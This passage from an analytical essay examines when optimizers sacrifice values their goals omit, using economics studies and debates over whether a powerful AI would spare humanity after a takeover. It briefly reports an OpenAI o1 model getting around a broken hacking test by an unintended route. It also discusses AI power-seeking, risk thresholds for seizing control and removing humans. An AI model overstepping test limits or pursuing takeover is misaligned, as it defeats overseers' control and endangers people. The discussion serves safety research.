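To find out why, Muralidharan and Sundararaman predicted each pupil's maths and language scores from earlier scores and family background, and treated anything above the prediction as extra learning. Pupils with more of this extra learning also did better in science and social studies. After accounting for it, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to their scores in those subjects. Apparently the teachers did nothing special for the untested subjects, and their pupils learned more from science books because they could read better.

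This differs from the help in the multitask model, where effort on one task makes effort on a complementary task easier. In Andhra Pradesh, students also used the skills they were taught for the tests in the untested subjects, so results there improved even without more effort. To know whether an omitted value will suffer, people therefore have to look at what the stated goal produces as well as what it uses up.

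These schools also had a lot of slack. About a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. A school that teaches for only half its hours can add a lot of arithmetic before taking time from anything else. The experiment therefore shows that reading helps science, but it doesn't show what would happen to science if teachers were already using every hour.

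### When everything can be converted

The rewards in these studies ranged from about 3% of a teacher's salary in Andhra Pradesh to around 40% of base pay in the Chinese factories, with the British doctors in between. The unrewarded work improved where the reward was smallest and declined most clearly where it was largest. The settings differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but critics of the separate-budgets view would expect this pattern.

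They object that budgets look separate only until somebody finds a way to convert one resource into another, as with the reef and the cure for cancer. A capable enough head teacher might retrain the music teacher, sell the piano to buy arithmetic software, or turn the music room into a computer lab. If an optimizer can convert any resource into any other, all goods draw on one shared budget, and the cost function in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the world after all.

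Holmstrom and Milgrom study a case of perfect conversion, in which an agent can move attention freely between tasks and the cost depends only on the total. Their example is a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and divide them however the owner likes. If the owner adds even the smallest bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts every hour into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the owner should offer no bonus if the neglected work is essential.

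More capable optimizers may also find ways to meet a goal without producing its helpful spillover. Raising reading scores helped science in Andhra Pradesh because most teachers did it by teaching children to read. A teacher can also raise scores by giving out the answers, as one did in South Carolina in 1989, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom. Muralidharan and Sundararaman dropped two cases of cheating from their second year of results in Andhra Pradesh. Knowing the answers to a reading test doesn't help children learn science. An optimizer that searched hard enough for the easiest way to get a high score might bypass reading, and science would no longer benefit.

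### What conversion costs

Defenders of separate budgets can reply that moving resources from one use to another always takes time or money. Retraining a music teacher takes months, and a second-hand piano sells for far less than it cost. Obstacles like these saved the marsh near the factory.

How quickly resources become harder to divert also matters. Suppose the head of the school whose former pupil left money for 10 hours of evening music can take over *x* of these hours for arithmetic. Doing so requires lawyers, paperwork and retraining, and each hour is harder to take than the one before. If this uses up *kx*² of the school's ordinary teaching hours, the net gain is *x* − *kx*², which is highest at *x* = 1/(2*k*).

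| Difficulty *k* | Music hours taken | Music hours left | Net gain in tested hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Part of an omitted good can survive even under a strict maximizer if resources get harder to move as more of them are moved. At the highest difficulty, most of the music survives under a head who doesn't care about it at all. The robot in the recommender example cut diversity to zero for a tiny gain because it could move the budget without difficulty.

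But a head who is five times better at dealing with lawyers and paperwork takes all 10 hours. Some tasks have a minimum requirement that no amount of skill can lower, such as the energy needed to lift a tonne of rock out of a mine. That minimum protects the rock only if the energy is worth more to the optimizer than the rock. Dealing with lawyers and paperwork has no obvious minimum.

People can also deliberately make it harder to convert one resource into another. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a bonus for the first kind doesn't draw attention away from the second. They also find that employers should limit outside work most strictly when the job itself is hard to measure. Designers could similarly give an AI system a fixed amount of computing time and no control over anyone else's. How long these barriers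 last depends on whether the system has the ability and opportunity to get around them.

The separate-budgets view is therefore right about many pairs of goods at present. But I think its defenders are wrong if they treat the separation as a fixed property of the goods, because a better pump or better legal advice can end it.

### How to tell whether budgets are separate

The obvious test of whether two goods compete is to reward the stated one more and watch the omitted one, but the field studies show how easily this can mislead. The researcher has to measure the omitted good for several years without the agents knowing, and compare these agents with similar ones who didn't get the reward. The agents must also have little slack, or they may raise the stated good without using anything the omitted good needs. But if they already face a strong reward, a slightly larger one may not change what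 they do.

Running the test in reverse avoids some of these problems. In the multitask model, the two tasks affect each other equally. With *c* = 0.5, raising the reward for either task from 1 to 2 cuts effort on the other from 0.67 to zero. Researchers could therefore make a group of schools teach an extra hour of music and see whether their test scores fall. Test scores are easy to measure, and researchers wouldn't have to quantify the value of music. A fall in scores would mean that the budgets overlap, while no fall would be good evidence of separate budgets if the schools had already been doing all they could for their scores.

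Another useful test is whether anyone pursuing the stated goal would pay for the resources that the omitted good uses. Laboratories looking for a cure for cancer don't bid for the limestone in coral reefs, because quarries sell it more cheaply. That is a reason to think that the reef and the cure have separate budgets for now. Laboratories would start bidding for the reef's limestone if they ever needed so much concrete, which is made with limestone, that the quarries ran short.

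No such test can show that the budgets will stay separate, because its result holds only for the conversions available at the time. Researchers would have to repeat it whenever a new technology made conversion easier, and a sufficiently capable AI system might discover such a technology before anyone tested for it. The tests also detect only a motive to take resources, and a system could damage an omitted good without one.

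## The case that sparing omitted values would cost almost nothing

Suppose a capable AI system could convert any resource into any other, so that every goal drew on the same supply. Omitted values might still survive if preserving them took so few resources that even a weak reason would be enough to spare them. People need one planet, and an AI system that could build in space would have the rest of the solar system and perhaps billions of other stars. According to the abundance argument, with that much available, slight concern for people would be enough to protect the planet, as would a modest price or a law that works only some of the time.

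The careful version of the argument is that a powerful AI system could use Earth, as the factory could use the forest, but would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. It does not include the careless claim, like Tipler's, that such systems would leave Earth alone because space has so much more to offer.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) attacks the careless version of the argument, but his numbers are the best starting point for the careful version. He imagines an AI system that surrounds the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that captures all its light. People would need the system to leave a hole in the shell so some light could reach Earth.

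The size of the hole follows from geometry. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*², so its share of the light is *r*²/4*d*². With a radius of about 6,400 km and a distance of about 150 million km, this comes to 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no unless he wanted what the $77 would buy. Giving money away at random wouldn't help either, because he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

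This is a good reply to anyone who thinks wealth alone makes an agent generous, but it would take little to change the result. If Arnault valued Earth at a billionth of his fortune, or $170, he would pay the $77. Even if he didn't care about Earth, a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine for taking its sunlight would give him an expected loss of $100, which is more than the $77 he would save.

Keeping people alive could take even less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or less than a twentieth of a cent on Arnault's scale. Growing their food takes at least a hundred times as much light, because crops capture so little of it, but that would still amount to only cents on the same scale.

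How much an AI system would give up also depends on what it spares. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats delay as the main loss. A system that had to keep people alive would expand its industry a little more slowly, probably losing less than a month. It would lose some resources during that delay because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth's environment would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of everything the system could eventually use. Keeping people only as *uploads*, or digital copies of their minds, might mean giving up a trillionth.

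A system that would devote only a trillionth of its resources to sparing people might therefore scan everyone's brain and boil the oceans. Most of the values in this debate, such as reefs, forests and the freedom to walk in them, take more resources to preserve than bare human survival, so an estimate of how likely people are to survive is too optimistic for omitted values in general.

Hardly anyone in this dispute rejects the arithmetic. The geometry is certain, and although the month's delay is only a rough guess, the system would still give up very little by sparing Earth if the delay were a year. People disagree about whether the system would have any reason to make such a small sacrifice, either because of its own goals or because of what others could offer or threaten.

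### How much concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI system completely indifferent to people would take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, just as the factory would take both the forest and the desert. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied by questioning the assumption of complete indifference. He estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would matter more than that gain.

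A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people routinely pay that much for things they barely care about. Christiano points out that people would spend far more to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are pretty sure don't exist. He expects an AI system's preferences to be similarly messy. There are many ways it could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it, and he knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that rules them all out.

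Soares answers that making an AI system care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He also doubts that slight concern would preserve the people who exist now. People who protect a wilderness might change it deeply, for example to end wild animals' suffering. An AI system might similarly replace humanity with something it liked better. The agent in the Bit Universe made the same kind of replacement when it turned the pattern 1010 into 1111.

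That second worry remains even though sparing people would take few resources. Suppose a system values humanity as it is at two billionths of everything it could have, and a redesigned humanity at three billionths. Both values exceed the share of resources it would give up by sparing Earth, so it won't strip the planet for materials. But it will redesign people, because even a very weak preference is enough to make it do that. Christiano's argument is a strong reason to doubt that an AI system would destroy people for their atoms, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would leave them as they are.

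Estimates of how likely AI systems are to care even slightly about people differ widely. Redwood Research thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It puts the chance that such a motive would be too weak at around 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive would protect people from industrial expansion. A reader who replied to the piece found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10% to 15%. Both agree that keeping people alive would take few resources. Neither has measured the motives of a system that could take over the world, so their estimates show little more than how much informed people disagree.

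Redwood Research's 20% figure includes the possibility that a system cares slightly but never gets around to acting on it. Human organizations are bad at minor priorities that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, because somebody still has to remember and arrange them. An AI system with vast spare attention might do better.

### Goals that leave a remainder

An AI system with a satiable goal might leave Earth alone without caring about it, because it had enough. Yudkowsky considers systems that use a few gigawatts and then stop, and he expects developers to replace them with more ambitious ones that earn more money. One ambitious system would be enough to use up the sunlight. He notes that some people stop working once they have earned $1 million, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

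Yudkowsky's evidence is an episode with o1, a model from OpenAI, in 2024. During a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training a model to solve hard problems produces this behavior by default. The episode is good evidence of persistence, but a single answer could complete the task. A system can work very hard towards a goal and still have no use for more resources after reaching it.

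Yudkowsky's more technical objection is that a satiable goal may not keep limiting what happens, because an AI system content with "good enough" could build a successor that never stopped. A lazy person might likewise create a tireless servant, since that would be the laziest way to get things done. He adds that if training gives a system a hundred different desires, a little more energy can probably always help satisfy at least one of them.

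Uncertainty can also give a system with a limited goal a reason to acquire more resources, as with Minsky's system, which didn't know how much computing power its proof would take. But the benefit of further resources can shrink very quickly. Suppose a system's only goal is to keep one machine running, and each backup halves the chance of losing it. Thirty backups bring that chance down to about one in a billion. If taking Earth would provide only a thirty-first, it would improve the odds by about half a billionth. An indifferent system would still take Earth for that gain, but one that valued Earth a billionth as much as its machine would spare it. A system with a satiable goal therefore gives up even less by sparing Earth, though one that seeks as much certainty as possible will always give up something.

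Risk aversion, by contrast, protects people only as long as they can resist. Suppose an AI system can have 1% of the world's resources by working lawfully, or can try to seize everything and end up with nothing if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If the value it gets rises only with the square root of its resources, it should try only when that chance is above 10%. Either system would try once success was nearly certain.

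Soares notes that caution could lead a superintelligent system to remove people, because people who have built one such system might build another, and removing them might be easier than watching them. Christiano thinks this matters mainly for weak systems, since a very powerful one could guard against people with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

A short time horizon can also reduce the incentive to seize power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of a system that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world won't help if it takes longer than that. But a system gives up little by sparing Earth only if it is patient. Redwood Research warns that an impatient system might lose more than a millionth of what it cares about by waiting a month. The same impatience would make a long campaign to seize power less attractive.

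### What trade guarantees

If an AI system neither cared about people nor had enough resources, people might be able to pay for their sunlight by working. The usual argument for this is the *law of comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

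| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, then swaps 15 of the hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia makes hot dogs faster than Sylvania does, but it could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on each hot dog. Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it spends on each of its own. The countries trade at two buns per hot dog, which is between these figures, so both save time.

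The calculation compares trading with not trading, and assumes each country keeps its land and people either way. It doesn't consider the option of taking Sylvania's land. That is why, as Yudkowsky points out, the law of comparative advantage didn't protect horses when cars arrived. Like Austria's draft animals, they often no longer produced enough to cover the cost of their feed.

People could end up in the same position. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day, counting the land that grows their food, and does a job that a robot could do for 1 unit. An AI system would gain by hiring the person at any wage below 1 unit. The person would be better off than with no wage, but couldn't live on it. If the system could take the land that supplies those 10 units, it could run ten robots instead. Soares similarly argues that a capable enough system could rearrange the matter in people's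 bodies into a better trading partner.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could still support people for a long time, depending on what the AI system is short of. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300.

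This works because Alice is short of time and Betty uses none of it. If Betty had to occupy Alice's only office for the hour, Alice would lose $1,000 in fees as well as paying the $300, so she would do her own taxes. Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AI. People don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI short of chips might hire them to maintain its servers and give them vaccine formulas or spare energy in return. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

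The system in Yudkowsky's essay is of that second kind, since it builds a Dyson sphere to get more energy. The arithmetic of comparative advantage is correct, and it guarantees some gain from a voluntary exchange, but not that people's work will be worth more than the sunlight they use.

### Giving omitted goods an owner

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, suggests that humanity could live as many retired people do, on what it owns instead of by selling its work. Someone choosing a country to retire to cares less about its inhabitants' values than about whether they will respect a newcomer's property. If AI systems keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants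 alive among much richer neighbours, though he admits that the neighbours might outbid them for scarce things, such as a house with a sea view.

Property rights help because an owner can refuse to sell. If Arnault would gain only $77 from Earth's sunlight, an owner who asks for $100 will keep it. The law could also give a reef or a forest an owner, such as a trust that is forbidden to sell. This partly answers the earlier worry that birds get nothing when a forest's owner sells the wood, but it protects only the goods that people remember to put in trust before the bidding starts.

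The harder problem is why a powerful system would obey the law. Salib and Goldstein model the present situation as a game between people and AI systems, which have no legal rights and can expect their owners to shut them down. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

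Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein would change the game by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, each gaining 3 per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each would have more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

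The result is fragile. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still its best choice, so contracts make peace possible but not certain. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking remains better. Peace is the better choice in their model only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange.

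In this model, the winner of a war also gets a single payment, but a real AI system could keep producing things with the resources it took. Salib and Goldstein recognize that the protection lasts only as long as human work is valuable to AI systems, so the difficulty about wages applies here too.

*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) gives a reason for AI systems not to rob people that doesn't depend on human work. If they did, each of them would have to worry about being robbed next. Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would collapse. The interviewer in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) summarizes the idea as saying that really smart AI systems would want some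 system of property rights themselves.

Assadi describes cases where this would fail. A single system that had overtaken everyone would have no other owners to reassure. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace. They might also agree that only AI systems can own things. *On Owning Galaxies* supports this last possibility with an analogy, that countries' treaties with one another give them no reason to honour the territory dogs mark on trees. It adds that a much smarter system could persuade people to sign away their property legally.

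In a comment on that essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that property could survive, but only if AI systems follow the instructions their developers wrote for them, including instructions to obey the law. Otherwise, he expects that nobody will get anything. Alexander thus thinks property depends on the systems' motives, while Assadi thinks it depends on how many systems there are and whether they fear one another. Slight fear would be enough, since each system would gain so little by taking Earth, but the fear would have to extend to attacks on people. AI systems could weaken it by announcing a clear rule about whom they would rob, such as "humans only."

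### The nearest resources go first

Earth's share of the Sun's output is tiny only for a system that has already built most of a Dyson sphere. An AI system would start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are. Suppose it began with energy equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and then doubled its supply again and again:

| Doublings | Energy supply, compared with Earth's sunlight | Share it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight |
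|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | All of it |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | About a thousandth |
| 20 | About a million times | About a millionth |
| 31 | The Sun's whole output | 4.5 parts in ten billion |

The abundance argument faces a timing objection. If the system's supply doubled every year, it would need 31 years to reach the last row. Until then, sparing Earth would take a much larger share of its current supply, so being willing to give up a billionth of that supply would not be enough.

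A patient system without rivals would judge the loss from working around people by how much less it would have in the end than if it used Earth freely, not by its current income. The difference might be a month's delay in a project that lasts billions of years. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, which would put such a system about ten days ahead.

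This reasoning doesn't hold for a system with rivals. Suppose two AI systems are the same size, each doubles its industry every month, and they will eventually divide the solar system in proportion to their size. If one of them loses a month by sparing Earth, it will be half as big as the other and get a third of the solar system instead of half, even though the delay barely reduces the total they share. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Redwood Research also lists an industrial race among the cases where slight concern for humans would not be enough to save them, unless the competitors could agree to slow down together.

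In the early period, an AI system could also do damage even if its goals required nothing that people have. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialization, which could ruin Earth's climate, are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Even if the system could later protect a reef with a tiny fraction of its resources, it would be too late for a reef that had died while its factories were being built.

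## How strong an optimizer must be before tradeoffs bind

An AI system could kill a reef long before it was strong enough to build a Dyson sphere. How strong it would have to be depends partly on how much slack there is, meaning resources it can use without harming the values its goal omits. On a common view, weak optimizers use only slack and harm nothing, while strong ones use it up and then sacrifice the omitted values, as a head teacher might fix the timetable before cutting music.

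If this view were right, there would be a safe range of optimization strength, and people could try to keep optimizers within it. Stating the view precisely requires one idea from economics, the shadow price of a constraint.

### The price of a limit

The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the best achievable score would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. For example, if one more teaching hour would let a school raise its test scores by 2 points, the shadow price of an hour is 2 points. The shadow price is zero if the school's best plan already leaves some hours empty, because another hour would add nothing.

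This rule is known as *complementary slackness*. With λ for the shadow price, it reads:

λ × (amount left unused) = 0

At the optimum, the unused amount of a resource, its marginal value to the optimizer, or both must be zero. If some of the resource is left over, having slightly more of it would not help the optimizer.

Neth's example of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), with the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, shows how the tradeoff between them depends on the optimizer's strength. The world starts at (3, 3), which leaves 4 of the 20 units unused. An optimizer tries to increase only happiness, and a law keeps beauty at 3 or above.

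A weak optimizer might not know how to raise happiness above 3.3. It stops there with about 2 units of resources unused. Extra resources would not help it, and neither would repealing the law, so neither limit binds.

A stronger optimizer uses all 4 units and raises happiness to 3.58. Beauty is still 3, and total value has gone from 6 to 6.58. The resource limit now binds. One more unit of resources would raise happiness by about 0.12, and lowering the legal minimum for beauty from 3 to 2 would raise it by about 0.42. Without the law, the optimizer would carry on:

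| Happiness | Beauty | Total value | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness, at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | None |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

By the time happiness reaches 4, the entire gain from the slack is gone. The best and worst points on this path also require similar optimizing ability. An optimizer that can produce 3.58 units of happiness makes people better off, but one that can produce 19% more leaves them with no beauty.

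### The cheaper source comes first

In that story the optimizer used the slack before it reduced beauty, but nothing in its goal requires this order. An optimizer that places no value on beauty can treat 11 units as slack at (3, 3): the 4 that nobody is using and 7 that it could take from beauty. It can't take the last unit because the formula counts one unit for beauty even at zero.

It will therefore start with whichever source takes less work per unit. Suppose that recovering a wasted unit takes two days of work, taking a unit from beauty takes one day, and the optimizer has four days. If it uses them to recover waste, it gets 2 units and happiness reaches 3.32. If it takes from beauty instead, it gets 4 units and happiness reaches 3.58, so it takes from beauty. Beauty falls to 2 and total value falls from 6 to 5.58, while the 4 wasted units remain unrecovered.

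This optimizer produces exactly as much happiness as the one that used up the slack, so nobody could tell them apart by their happiness scores, even though one raised total value by 0.58 and the other lowered it by 0.42.

Using slack is often harder than taking resources from an omitted value, because somebody has to find the waste first and the people who benefit from it may resist. A head teacher who wants to fix the timetable has to negotiate with every department, but can cancel the choir with one email. The Chinese factory workers likewise cut corners even though they had effort to spare.

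So a weak optimizer is safe only if slack is easier to reach than the things people value. This condition is separate from how much slack exists.

### How much slack there is

Economists have measured something close to slack by comparing the *total factor productivity* of factories that make similar products. This is how much a factory produces from a given set of inputs, such as labour, machines and materials. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. In China and India the average ratio is more than five. A factory that is ahead one year is usually still ahead the next.

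These productivity gaps have not closed since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) covers 86 American manufacturing industries and compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. In the average industry, the higher-ranked plant was about 1.6 times as productive as the lower-ranked one in 1987 and 1.7 times in 2021. The increase is smaller if larger plants are given more weight.

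The economist Harvey Leibenstein had argued much earlier that waste inside firms matters more than economists assumed. An economy can put its resources to the wrong uses, which is roughly like being at the wrong point on the Pareto frontier, or get too little out of them wherever they are, which puts it inside the frontier. Leibenstein called the second problem *X-inefficiency*. In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), he reviewed studies of monopolies and trade barriers and found that the computed gains from moving resources to better uses were "exceedingly small". In a later note on the article, *This Week's Citation Classic*, he put X-inefficiency at up to 30 times the size of the loss from misallocated resources and attributed it to incomplete employment contracts, workers' discretion over how hard they try, and firms that don't maximize profits.

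Not all of the productivity gap between plants is recoverable waste. Syverson calls total factor productivity a measure of economists' ignorance, because it includes every difference in output that the measured inputs don't explain. A plant may look productive because it has better-trained workers, or because it has few competitors and can charge more. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Some of that fifth looks recoverable, since 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, which could presumably copy each other.

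AI systems have begun to recover slack that skilled people had missed. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. That is a lot of computing but a small share of the total, and Google's engineers had already worked on the problem for years. The recovered capacity didn't stay slack, because Google could give those machines other work.

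An American plant that moved from the 10th percentile of productivity to the 90th would not quite double its output. An optimizer that doubled its resource use every year would use up that gain within a year. However, this compares plants only with the best existing ones, and nobody knows how far those are from what is physically possible. A much stronger optimizer might find waste that today's best engineers miss.

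### Competition and slack

Competition can use up slack even when no single competitor is very capable, as Syverson's research on ready-mixed concrete illustrates. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with their neighbours, and wasteful plants can survive only where customers have few alternatives. In areas with a lot of construction, customers have many plants to choose from, so the least productive plants there are more productive than the least productive plants elsewhere, and the gap between the best and worst is smaller.

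Competition also changes the plants that survive it. Syverson describes a study of American iron ore mines, which produced about two tons per worker-hour for several decades. Around 1980, cheap Brazilian ore reached the Great Lakes. By 1985 the American mines produced four tons per worker-hour, mostly because they relaxed strict rules about which workers could do which jobs.

The mines also got rid of workers they no longer needed. The old rules were slack to an economist measuring output, but they may have given miners secure jobs or easier days, which people value and output omits. Part of the gap between productive and unproductive plants may therefore consist of omitted attributes, in which case closing the gap would mean losing some of what people value.

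Scott Alexander made the best-known general argument that competition destroys slack. When competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who give it up prosper, and the rest must copy them or fail. Once everyone left has given it up, nobody has an advantage, and they have all lost something they valued.

In one of his illustrations, a few rats reach an island with so much food that they have time for art. To illustrate the effect of this slack with invented numbers, suppose that ten rats make art and their group grows by 2% a generation, while ten others spend all their time on food and their group grows by 3%. After 230 generations, the island has about 9,900 rats, close to the 10,000 it can feed, and about 950 of them make art.

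The number of artists has risen 95-fold because the island had room for both groups to grow, so an observer could easily conclude that art and food don't compete. But the island is now full. If the other rats keep the same advantage, only about 110 artists will be left after another 230 generations, without any rat becoming cleverer.

Alexander names four things that hold this process back: excess resources, physical limits, markets and elections that reward people for satisfying others, and coordination. He thinks excess resources are temporary, and compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when there is plenty of food until enough animals find it. Technology can also weaken the other protections. For example, a coffee plantation that had to treat its workers tolerably can replace them with robots.

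Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He calls the present a "dreamtime", in which wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes and lets them act on values that do little for their survival or reproduction. He expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, because the economy can't grow fast enough forever to keep up with groups that have many children. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would be 10³⁰⁰⁰ times as large after a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

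Hanson allows that strong central controls could stop this, and he thinks the descendants would be basically happy anyway. One reader objected that whoever is in charge will probably restrict reproduction when it starts to cause problems. The argument also covers a million years, so it is good evidence that slack cannot last forever under free competition, but weak evidence about the next century.

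Christiano's version of the argument is about AI and could apply much sooner. Organizations pursue a mixture of goals, and organizations that focus on easily measured goals, such as profit, tend to gain control of more resources. He expects AI to make measurable goals even easier to pursue relative to others, which would shift resources towards them even if competition got no fiercer.

A critic of this view replies that organizations face less pressure than it suggests. The biggest technology companies hold enormous cash reserves, governments regulate finance and health care heavily, and if AI makes the world much richer, people can tolerate a great deal of inefficiency. A company that maximizes a narrow measure such as revenue growth may also go bankrupt sooner than one that plans ahead. Christiano answers that long-term profit is easy to measure too. The American factory data give the critic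 some support, since 34 years of competition did not narrow the gap between plants.

### Protecting slack by agreement

People can also agree to stop competing over a value. If all the rats had to spend the same share of their time on art, and punished any that didn't, making art would no longer be a disadvantage. Alexander says this takes an agreement and some way to enforce it. Governments have both, and so do guilds, professions and groups of friends. An agreement can sometimes begin with only some of the people involved. For example, scientists can start giving more credit to colleagues with careful methods, and careless ones will gradually lose their advantage.

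Enforcing a law gets harder as optimizers get stronger, because a stronger optimizer would gain more by evading the law or getting it repealed. In the example with happiness and beauty, the law that kept beauty at 3 did not limit the weak optimizer, which could not have raised happiness beyond 3.3 anyway. The same law lowers happiness by about 0.22 units for an optimizer that could otherwise reach 3.8, and by about 0.66 for one that could otherwise reach 4.25.

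A long record of compliance may therefore be misleading. If an optimizer had obeyed the law for years while slack was plentiful, regulators would know only that it obeys when doing so doesn't interfere with its goal. They would learn more by testing it in a situation where obeying the law made that goal harder to achieve.

Governments also face competitive pressure. A country that relaxes its rules may attract businesses from one that doesn't, which gives other countries a reason to relax theirs. International agreements can help, as the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals did, but they have to include the countries that would gain most by staying out.

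### Whether anyone can predict the turning point

The best-known measurements of how true value changes with optimization strength come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people's real preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized answers against the smaller models, the scores from those models kept rising, while the scores from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell. Neth cites these curves as a more realistic case of the pattern in the example with happiness and beauty.

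Gao and colleagues measured strength by a distance *d*, which reflects how far the optimized answers have moved from those of the original model. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the gain in true score closely followed a simple formula:

gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. In principle, researchers can estimate both numbers from the early part of the curve and predict the peak before reaching it.

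Small measurement errors can move the predicted peak a lot. Suppose the gain is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 1.6 at *d* = 2. Then α is 1, β is 0.1 and the peak is at 5. If the second measurement had been 1.65, 3% higher, the predicted peak would be at 6.5. An optimizer that went to 6.5 when the real peak was at 5 would lose 9% of the maximum gain. That loss is tolerable, but Gao and colleagues could measure the true score whenever they liked, and people can rarely do that for the things they leave out of a goal.

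These curves are also not evidence about resources. The true score fell because the optimization exploited mistakes in the smaller reward models, which can happen without any shortage. When the cause is a shared budget, prediction can be harder. In the example with happiness and beauty, total value rises by 1 for each unit of happiness until the slack runs out at 3.58. It then falls, at first by 0.5 per unit and then increasingly fast. Because the curve is straight until that point, even someone who tracked total value perfectly would have no warning. To predict the turn, they would need to know how much slack was left and whether the optimizer would use it first.

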